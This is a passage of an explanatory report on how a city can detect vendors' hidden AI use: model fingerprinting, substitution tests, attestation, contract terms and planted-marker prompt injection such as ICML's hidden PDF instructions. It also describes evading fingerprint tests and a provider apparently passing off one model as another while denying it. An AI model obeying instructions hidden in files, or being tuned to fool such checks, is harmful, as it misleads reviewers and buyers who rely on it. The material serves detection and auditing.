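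Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, uses ordinary questions instead, such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Models are bad at being random, and each is bad in its own way. In 30 tries, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly said 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly said 53. The test, published in July 2026, works as follows:

1. Take ten one-word tasks (numbers, letters, colours, cities, a coin flip and so on) in four languages, which gives 40 questions.
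2. Put each question to a trusted copy of the claimed model 15 or 30 times and record the share of each answer.
3. Do the same with the service under test.
4. For each question, calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares.
5. Average the results, and accept the vendor's claim if the average is no higher than a chosen threshold.

For shares p and q, with m as their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

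JSD = ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i/m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i/m_i)

It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sources have no answer in common. Suppose a question has only three answers, and the city compares two services with its trusted copy:

| | "42" | "37" | "57" | JSD from the trusted copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted copy | 70% | 20% | 10% | |
| Service A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.01 |
| Service B | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.37 |

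For service B, the averages are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The first sum is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 × log₂(1) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4), or 0.565 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.365. The second sum is the same because the two sets of shares have the same values in reverse order. With a threshold of 0.2, the test would accept service A and reject service B.

Bruckner collected answers from 165 models through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many model providers. Across all 40 questions, two halves of one model's answers had a median divergence of 0.14, compared with 0.46 for answers from different models. The equal error rate was 7.3%, which means at one threshold the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of true claims and wrongly accepted 7.3% of false ones. With eight questions, or about 120 queries, the equal error rate was 10.6%.

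At the 7.3% threshold, a rejection multiplies the odds of a substitution by about 13. If one in ten services ran a different model from the one advertised, about 59% of rejections would be correct. A rejection therefore justifies asking the vendor for an explanation, but not making an accusation.

Real error rates are probably higher, because this test represented true claims by comparing two halves of the same run. When the trusted copy and the tested copy came from different providers, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. In 10 of 34 such pairs, the copies were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner overstates this result by saying that these ten pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do. The typical distance between different models is much larger than the 5% cut-off.

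#### Naming the family

Bruckner guessed a model's family by finding the nearest other model in the collection. This was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance, which makes it a useful hint but poor evidence on its own. For example, an Nvidia model built from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama, presumably because Nvidia's further training had changed its behavior.

The most striking match was between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, and an open Qwen model. Their divergence was 0.141, almost exactly the median between two halves of the same model's answers, so the test could not distinguish them. Parikh later found the same match using different questions, with each model the other's nearest neighbour. Writer may well have built Palmyra X5 on Qwen, though similar answers don't prove that it did.

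#### Picking one model from a list

*Forty Questions*, from October 2026, asks everyday questions such as "Name a smell" and picks the likeliest of 94 models. It builds each model's profile by asking 96 questions eight times. If a model gave a certain answer n times in N tries, and V is the number of distinct answers from all the models plus one, the answer's estimated probability is

(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)

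Suppose one model said "petrichor" six times out of eight, another never did, and V is 20. The probabilities are 6.1/10 and 0.1/10, so the first model is 61 times as likely as the second to give that answer. The method multiplies these probabilities over all the questions and chooses the model with the highest product.

Parikh's method identified the exact model 92.5% of the time from forty answers, one per question, against 1.1% by chance. This is consistent with Bruckner's 59.5%, because Parikh's method had a profile of the model it was trying to identify, while Bruckner left that model out and inferred its family from related models. Accuracy also depended on the scoring. In a comparison on 66 of the questions, forty answers identified the model 92% of the time with Parikh's scoring and 65% with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is hard to estimate from one answer per question.

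A system prompt such as "You are Ava, a friendly assistant" lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 points. Like the traffic classifier, the method always returns one of its known models, even when the service is a rule-based chatbot.

Parikh then tested 96 OpenRouter endpoints advertised as serving 13 open models, and 92 matched their listings. One of the other four, advertised as Llama 4 Maverick, gave answers like those of Google's Gemma 4. Its output named Gemma 4 as the model in two of three tries. OpenRouter billed three messages at 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, which are exactly the counts for Gemma 4, while Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. The provider insisted that it served Maverick but did not address the token counts. Substitution is by far the best explanation because the answers, the self-identification and the token counts all point to Gemma 4.

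Of the other three mismatches, one fits the claimed model with its reasoning turned off. Parikh could not resolve the other two, one of which occurred on the model developer's own service. A mismatch is a reason to look further, as Parikh did, before drawing a conclusion.

### Model equality testing

A buyer who has a trusted copy of the claimed model can compare longer answers as well. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from the trusted copy and from the service, then test whether both sets could have come from the same source. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which their characters agree. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

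average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If answers agree at 12 positions on average within each set but at only 8 between the sets, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 8) = 8. To judge whether 8 is large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the result each time. If only 1% of the shuffles give 8 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the sets.

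Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 did not match the weights that Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar. A provider could cause a mismatch without switching models, by quantizing the weights (storing them less precisely to save memory), adding a watermark or implementing a setting wrongly. But some endpoints differed from Meta's weights as much as an unrelated model would.

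The test can also miss a substitution that affects only some requests. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantized model with answers from the original. When 20% of the answers came from the quantized model, the test flagged the mixture no more often than chance.

### False alarms on honest services

An equality test detects any change in the answers, and vendors have good reasons to change them. A customer-support assistant has a long system prompt and perhaps a lower temperature, so its answers differ from those of the same model without instructions. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several tests on five models under six configurations, most of which used prompts for jobs such as customer support or medical triage. IRIS, one of the tests in the table, prompts models for random numbers, much as Bruckner does. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the counts.

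| Test | True claims rejected (of 30) | Substitutions caught (of 60) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 29 | 60 | 1.0 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 | 1.2 |
| IRIS | 6 | 48 | 4.0 |
| KBF | 0 | 60 | 10 or more |

Under these conditions, a flag from model equality testing was worthless as evidence of substitution, because the test flagged almost everything. KBF, the team's own method, uses questions about obscure numerical facts that the claimed model answers consistently, whether rightly or wrongly. For example, if a model always gives the same wrong height for a minor mountain, that error helps identify it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers differed from its own stored answers 1.3% of the time, while answers from a service sold as Sonnet 4.6 on one reseller's platform differed from them 43.8% of the time. KBF flagged 7 of 28 reseller endpoints.

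Tian's separate test supports KBF, which flagged 3% of honest sessions and caught 97% of substitutions in long conversations. KBF didn't work for one of the models because it had too few stable facts. Tian also found that equality tests rejected honest models at least 55% of the time when the trusted answers came from fresh conversations and the service's came from long ones. Tian's remedy, LINEUP, sends the trusted copy the same conversation as the service before comparing replies. It flagged 5.6% of honest sessions and caught 81% of substitutions after four replies.

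*API-TAIL* (2026) allows for honest variation in a different way, but needs the claimed model's weights. It measures how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, adjusts for a single temperature across the batch, and counts the answers that are still improbable. It flagged at most 6.9% of audits on any of 26 honest endpoints. When a provider sent 10% of 200 requests to another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where an older Qwen model replaced a newer one, it never detected the substitution. An equality test adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation detected none of the 10% substitutions the study tried it on.

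### Token counts and deliberate disguise

Many model APIs report input token counts, which seem to offer an easy way to recognise a model's family. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, August 2026) compares the counts that pairs of models report for 30 texts. If one model counts 12, 30 and 45 tokens for three texts and the other counts 15, 33 and 48, the constant difference of 3 suggests that both split text in the same way and one adds a short fixed instruction. Each pair's score is the share of texts that have the most common difference.

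The method made no errors on the 12 pairs that Chen used to set the threshold. Of 12 other pairs not used to set it, only six returned enough data for a verdict (50% coverage). The method recognised two of the four same-family pairs among those six (50% sensitivity). With so few pairs, the true sensitivity could be between 15% and 85%.

Two models in one family can produce different token counts for the same text, so a mismatch doesn't rule out a shared family. Parikh's use of token counts was sounder because it compared services whose providers claimed to run exactly the same model.

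A dishonest provider may also recognise the test questions. Tian trained a simple classifier that spotted 98% of several common kinds of test question, including random-number ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary requests. A provider could use such a classifier to send test questions to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. Bruckner expects that rewording the questions would make this difficult, but did not test it. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) found in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* that a provider can also adapt a weaker model to pass representative fingerprint tests as a stronger one.

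### The invoice service

These methods can reveal very little about the hosted invoice service. It accepts only scans and fills in three fixed fields, so the city can't ask it to name a smell. Fingerprints also depend on questions with no single right answer, but an invoice has only one correct total. If the service and a trusted model both read a clear scan as 1,240.00 a hundred times, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their answers is zero, whatever software the service runs.

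A vendor's instructions can hide a model's fingerprint even when the output is a little richer. Parikh cites *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026), in which adding one sentence about tone lowered a score for recognising copies of a model from 0.978 to 0.547 on short structured outputs.

The city may still be able to tell whether the service uses a model at all by submitting the same smudged invoice 50 times. Hand-written rules and most text-recognition programs would return the same result every time, so an amount that switches between several plausible values would suggest a generative model. An unchanging amount would show very little, because about 90% of questions in Bruckner's data got the same answer every time from the same provider at temperature 0, and the vendor may also store its first result and return it for identical files.

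Another test is to submit an invoice that takes some understanding to read, such as one with the amount written out in Portuguese and the date given as "the Tuesday after Easter". If the service returns the correct amount and date within seconds, simple rules are an unlikely explanation. There seem to be no published error rates for tests like these, so the city should first try the same invoices on a text-recognition product known to contain no generative model.

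Even with good evidence that the service uses a model, the city probably can't tell which one. It could compare the service's mistakes on a few hundred difficult scans with those of several known models, but the vendor's image processing and instructions would also affect the mistakes.

### A help desk where staff paste answers

If the vendor also runs a chat help desk and a program writes all the replies, the city could use AdaptPrint to identify the model behind it. AdaptPrint sends questions on the service's own subject, so they look ordinary and the service is less likely to refuse them. It gives candidate models the same questions, along with prompts based on the service's replies, and picks the candidate with the most similar answers. Across 18 different system prompts, it ranked the right model first among 27 candidates 80.6% of the time.

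Suppose employees answer the questions and sometimes paste in a chatbot's reply. Few of them would answer forty one-word questions, and the answers they wrote themselves would not help identify the chatbot. An employee might also use ChatGPT for one reply, Claude for the next and no model for the third. If one reply in five comes from a chatbot, a test that combines twenty replies would include about four from a chatbot, and the other sixteen would dilute the evidence.

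If an employee gives a chatbot the whole conversation and pastes its replies, those replies may also imitate the earlier ones, which could make the model harder to identify. Tian found that a classifier's detection rate for DeepSeek fell from 97% to 72% when DeepSeek took over a conversation that Claude Sonnet had begun, because DeepSeek imitated the earlier replies. However, Tian tested only conversations between models and simulated users.

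The city would do better to check each reply for leftover chat phrases or tagged links, and to run a text detector on the longer ones. Timing can also help, because nobody types 400 words in ten seconds, though an employee may have pasted a stored answer that a colleague wrote. Good evidence of this kind would show that a model worded some of the replies, but the help desk would not count as model-dependent if the staff could carry on without the chatbot.

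### Hardware attestation

A cooperating vendor can provide much stronger proof of which model is running. In hardware attestation, the model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates programs and data from the rest of the machine. The hardware hashes the software and weights loaded there and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The city checks the signature, then compares the hash with the one published for the claimed model. Swapping the model would change the hash, however well the substitute imitated the original's answers.

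This protection slows the model modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia processor with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced output by about 3%, though the first word of each answer took 16% longer to arrive. With one request at a time, it reduced output by about 15%.

The city would still have to trust the hardware manufacturer and have a reliable source for the expected hash. The software would also have to be open so that someone could inspect it, because a matching hash confirms that the program is the expected one but doesn't show what it does. If the vendor rents a closed model, the model company has to offer the attestation.

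Attesting the model also doesn't prove that the invoice service sends every scan to it. To prove that, the vendor would have to attest its own program as well. A vendor that says it uses no model would likewise have to attest the whole invoice program, let the city read the source code, and show that the program cannot call an outside service.

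## Contract terms, work records and planted markers

The vendor holds the server logs, drafts and chat logs, so the best time to arrange access to them is before work starts. The city can also prepare its own evidence by collecting drafts as the work proceeds or hiding a marker in the files it supplies.

### What public buyers require

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published model AI clauses in March 2025, three months after the government hired Deloitte for the report with the invented references. The clauses cover sellers that may use AI in providing a service, as well as made-to-order AI systems, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* (2025). That description would probably include a report that a model only polished, because it doesn't depend on how much of the wording a model supplies. Agencies don't have to use the clauses, but Dawson,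 Clarke and colleagues expect other customers to adopt at least parts of them (*New model clauses for AI*, 2025).

The clauses require the seller to hand over certain records on request. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* points out that this duty lasts only while the seller is using AI to deliver the services. A consultant who stopped using a chatbot in March could refuse a request made in May. Another clause bans certain AI systems anywhere in the seller's supply chain, including among subcontractors.

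British guidance concentrates on the bid. The Cabinet Office's *PPN 017*, a policy note for public buyers, suggests that they ask suppliers to disclose any use of AI in writing tenders, but doesn't prohibit it. The note compares the risks with those of hiring a bid writer. Sanchez-Graells's *Did you use AI to write this tender?* discusses the 2024 version, which also raised the question of how the supplier would use AI to deliver the contract. To check a supplier's answer, the buyer needs a right to do so in the contract.

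In March 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, drafted a clause that would have made contractors identify the AI systems they used in performing a contract, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). GSA dropped that broad duty from the final clause, which has been in effect since October 19 and applies only when the government is buying AI. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause excludes a contractor's internal use of AI unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. It would normally not apply to consultants who wrote a federal report with ChatGPT.

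The invoice service is different because a hidden model there would process the government's data. The GSA's AI contract clause covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles such data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. But an officer who doesn't know about the model has little reason to put the clause in the contract.

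| | Australian model clauses | UK guidance | US GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the vendor discloses | Records, on request | AI use in the bid, if the buyer asks | Material violations within 72 hours, and harmful changes to the model within seven days |
| A report that a model polished | Probably covered | Covers the bid, not the report | Normally not covered |
| Subcontractors | May not use banned AI systems | The buyer has to ask | Bound if they handle government data |
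| The buyer's right to check | Records, while the seller uses AI | None from the guidance itself | Automated tests of the language model |

The GSA's right to test would help an agency examine a model it knows about. It would not let the agency read a consultant's drafts. For its next contract, the city could combine the useful parts of all three and fill the gaps:

- For each chapter or source file, the vendor states whether a model wrote, rewrote or edited any of it. Correcting spelling and grammar doesn't count.
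- The vendor names every model that the delivered software or service uses, including models that only its own servers call, and supplies an AI SBOM.
- Every subcontractor has the same duties.
- The vendor keeps its drafts, tool logs and server records for two years after the final payment, and produces them within ten working days of a request.
- The city may put hidden markers in the files it supplies.

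### What work records can show

Drafts are most convincing if the city receives them while the work is going on. A vendor that first hears of the request in December can ask a model to write rough "earlier" versions of the finished report, whereas one that sends a draft every Friday would have to plan the deception from the first week. Consultants who don't want to show unfinished work can keep each draft and send only its hash. In a dispute, the city can check the drafts against the hashes. A match shows that the draft existed by the date its hash was sent, but not that a person wrote it.

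Real drafts usually contain material missing from the final version, such as an abandoned table or a colleague's objection. They should also match the project's timeline. If a draft dated March 3 quotes an email that the city sent on March 20, someone has changed the draft or its date.

Edit histories are easier to fake than they look, because a script can type in a model's text with pauses and corrections.

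Source notes are better evidence of the analysis than of the wording. If the report says that the city pays 31% of its invoices late, the consultants should have a spreadsheet that calculates that figure from the city's payment records. A model could have built the spreadsheet, but the city can at least check the result. Notes of interviews with city staff are harder to invent, because the staff can say whether the meetings took place and what they discussed.

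Logs from a chat product come closest to showing what a model did. They can show whether the model polished a finished chapter or wrote one from notes, which no detector can reliably tell. The vendor could delete conversations or export only the harmless ones, so the city should also ask for the model company's bills and check whether the amounts are plausible. Even a complete log covers only one account. A log from Deloitte's own chat tool, for example, would have missed its staff's use of ChatGPT.

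An interview tests whether the named author knows the work. The city might ask which explanations for the late payments the author rejected, and have the author repeat one of the calculations. But a consultant who used a model can study the generated report beforehand, and an honest author may have forgotten details from six months ago. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of consultants who wrote their own chapters would answer well, as would 60% of those who had a model write them. Good answers would then multiply the odds of human authorship by only 1.5, and poor answers would multiply the odds of model use by four.

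The questions also need precise wording. *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a New York court ruling, recounts a professor's meeting with a student about an essay. By the student's account, the professor asked whether he had used Grammarly, as a generative AI program, to write the essay, and he said no. The professor reported that the student denied fabricating the essay with AI but said he "did use grammarly". Both accounts could be accurate, since Grammarly corrects grammar and generates text. The city should ask separately about spelling correction, rewriting and drafting, and have the author sign a note of the answers.

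### Planted markers

A planted marker is an instruction that the buyer hides in a file for the vendor. Someone reading the file won't normally see it, but a model that processes the file may follow it and include a chosen phrase in its answer. This technique is called prompt injection, and it is also used in attacks.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried planted markers in 2026 on the researchers who reviewed its papers. Some reviewers were banned from using language models, and others could use them to understand papers and polish reviews. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any model to include both in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

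They found 795 violations by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. These violations made up about 1% of all the conference's reviews and a higher share of those written under the ban. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers.

In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The detection rate for real reviews was probably lower, because a reviewer could find the instruction, rewrite the answer or delete an odd phrase. Agarwal and colleagues accept that they may have caught only the most careless users, so 795 is a minimum.

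#### How random choice limits false positives

The method is based on Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. Suppose the organisers pick one marker at random from a set of W phrases, and a human reviewer who never sees it happens to use k of the W phrases. The chance that the marker is one of those k is

k / W

As with a watermark's secret key, this holds however the person writes.

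The set of phrases has to suit the purpose, though. Rao and colleagues made one set of 109,989 invented citations, such as "Baker et al. (2018)", by combining 9,999 surnames with 11 years. Another set had 1,000 rare technical terms. They searched 10,022 unmarked reviews from 2021 for both. The reviews contained an average of 0.032 of the citations each, so the chance of wrongly flagging a review would be about 1 in 3.4 million. They contained an average of 4.56 of the technical terms each, which gives a false positive rate of 0.46%, or about 46 of the 10,022 reviews.

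Adding up every review's chance of a false positive gives an upper limit on the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in the whole collection. For the citations, this limit is 10,022 × 0.032 / 109,989, or about 0.3%. ICML calculated 0.01% for its own reviews.

A standard method, the Bonferroni correction, would divide the permitted error equally among the reviews. With a 1% limit, each review could contain at most 0.11 of the citations. Any review that contained its marker would exceed that, so the test could never flag a review. Rao and colleagues instead add up the actual matches. If the total is too high, they set aside the reviews or phrases with the most matches, before checking which markers had been drawn. They tested this by mixing 100 marked, generated reviews into the collection. With citations as markers, the test detected all 100 at a 1% limit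 and 92 at a 0.1% limit, without a false positive. With technical terms, it detected none at the 1% limit.

Rao and colleagues also measured how often models inserted each kind of marker when the instruction was in white text at the end of the paper. The ranges cover several models from 2024 and early 2025.

| Marker | Model inserted it | Survived a paraphrase by another model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 95–100% | 94–100% |
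| Set opening words | 80–96% | 0% |
| Rare technical term | 45–95% | 81–95% |

The position of the instruction mattered. In two smaller tests that put instructions in the middle of a paper, GPT-4o inserted an invented citation 46% of the time and the set opening words 21% of the time. The method also worked on grant proposals. GPT-4o inserted the citation in 89% of its reviews of 52 proposals.

#### A marker in the city's files

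The city could hide a marker in the payments manual it sends the consultants. If it picks the marker at random from 100,000 phrases, 20 of which would appear in the finished report by chance, the false positive rate is 0.02%. If a model-generated report has a 50% chance of containing the marker, finding it multiplies the odds that a model generated the report by 2,500, which raises a 10% probability to 99.6%. If the marker is absent, the probability falls only to about 5%.

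The 50% is a guess, because the models in Rao and colleagues' tests wrote a short review of one file, whereas consultants work from dozens of files and revise for weeks. A model that never reads the manual can't insert the marker. The city should first try the marked manual on several current models. It should also deposit the chosen phrase with a third party before sending the file, so that the vendor can't claim the city picked the phrase after reading the report.

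An unusual but harmless phrase is a safer marker here than an invented citation, which would plant an error in a report the city is paying for. If the phrase appears in the report, a model has almost certainly processed the manual, perhaps only to summarise it, and someone, though not necessarily on the vendor's staff, has used the output.

The calculation also assumes that no person saw the instruction. A screen reader may read white text aloud to a blind consultant, who could reasonably take it for part of the brief and include the phrase. Choosing the phrase at random doesn't prevent this. ICML's organisers read every flagged review to check that it wasn't just mentioning the hidden text, and the city would need to ask how the phrase got into the report.

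### Consent and fairness

Every ICML reviewer under the ban had either chosen it or said they would accept either rule. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* put some pressure on that choice by requiring authors who wanted model-free reviews of their own papers to be willing to follow the ban themselves. Agreeing to the ban also didn't mean agreeing to a hidden test. But the method was public for almost the whole review period and still caught 795 reviews, so announcing a marker doesn't make it useless. The city can therefore tell vendors in the contract that it may mark its files, and would miss only vendors careful enough to look for the marks.

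Without such a clause, the city would be secretly trying to manipulate a supplier's software. It would also be unfair to use a marker against a vendor that had said it would summarise the city's documents with a model. The marker is useful for testing a vendor's claim that it used no model.

ICML's penalty was severe because rejecting a paper also punished any co-authors, whether or not they knew how their colleague had written a review. A city would make a similar mistake if it cancelled a whole contract over one subcontractor's summary.

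The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* quotes one critic, Atito, who calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" and says that reviewers get too much of the blame for the problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who worked on both the method and its use at ICML, answers that the method is feasible and that researchers strongly supported it. Atito's objection applies less to consultants, who charge for their time.

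### Detector scores in a dispute

Most disputes over detector scores so far have involved students. In the New York case, Turnitin gave Orion Newby's essay an AI score of 100%, and Adelphi University ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Newby, who is autistic, denied using AI to write the essay. His parents ran it through two other detectors, and both returned a 0% chance of AI writing.

In January 2026 the court annulled the university's finding without ruling on the accuracy of Turnitin or any other detector. The professor had later emailed Newby to say that he expected the university to make its own decision and to encourage him to contest the charge. The court thought this email at least weakened the case against Newby. The university had also ignored the parents' results, denied Newby an adviser, and let the official who issued the finding decide the appeal.

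The ruling doesn't specify what corroboration would have been enough, but an earlier case gives a better idea. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to order a high school to lift a student's penalty while the case continued. Besides a Turnitin flag, the school had a revision history showing that the student spent about 52 minutes in the document, while most classmates spent seven to nine hours. The work also cited books that do not exist.

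Anyone can check whether a cited book exists or look at a document's revision history, but an AI detector's score is much harder to check. In The College Fix's *Plagiarism expert warns of AI false positives following Adelphi University lawsuit*, the consultant Jonathan Bailey says that a reader can judge the matching passages in a plagiarism report, while a detector's score comes with no reasons to examine.

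These rulings apply only partly to a commercial contract. Both courts asked whether a school had acted reasonably, and New York law gives private schools broad discretion over discipline. The city would not have that discretion if it sued for its money back. It would normally have to prove that the vendor had probably broken the contract, and then argue over how much it was owed. But each side in a commercial lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents from the other, so the city might obtain the chat logs that a school rarely sees. Deloitte's partial refund does not show what a court would accept as proof, because the firm had already admitted the errors.

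The vendor could respond as Newby's parents did, with passing results from other detectors. The city could not tell if the vendor had tried ten detectors and shown only the two most favourable results. The contract should therefore name the detector, version and threshold in advance. It can also say that a flag entitles the city only to the work records, and that the city may withhold payment only if the vendor fails to produce them or they show a breach. An honest vendor whose work is wrongly flagged would then only have to produce its records.

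### Whether disclosure could replace detection

A buyer has good reason to ask the vendor about AI use instead of trying to detect it. The vendor knows whether a model wrote a chapter or only polished it, what data the model received and who checked the result. Asking also avoids accusing people whose ordinary prose looks generated. The British guidance comes close to this approach.

The objection is that disclosure nobody checks rewards the vendor that keeps quiet. A firm that admits to using AI may face awkward questions or a demand for a lower fee, which it could avoid by hiding its use. The British sample questions are labelled "not scored", but Winning the Business' *UK Procurement Updates* notes that it isn't clear how buyers will use the answers, so a bidder could sensibly decide that silence is safer. *UK Procurement Updates* also cites a survey in which only 15% of the 275 respondents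 said that a buyer had asked about AI in their proposals. The Linux kernel's abandoned labelling rule, which many contributors seem to have ignored, also supports the objection.

I think the objection is right about disclosure without checks, but the checks don't have to catch every vendor that lies. Suppose that admitting AI use costs a vendor $5,000, and that a false denial costs it $50,000 if the city finds out. A vendor that cares only about money will tell the truth when the chance of discovery is above 10%. If an audit of the work records has a 50% chance of finding hidden use, the city has to audit slightly more than one report in five.

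The city should choose those reports at random. If it chose them by detector score, it would always audit firms whose house style happens to score high and almost never audit firms that use a good humanizer.
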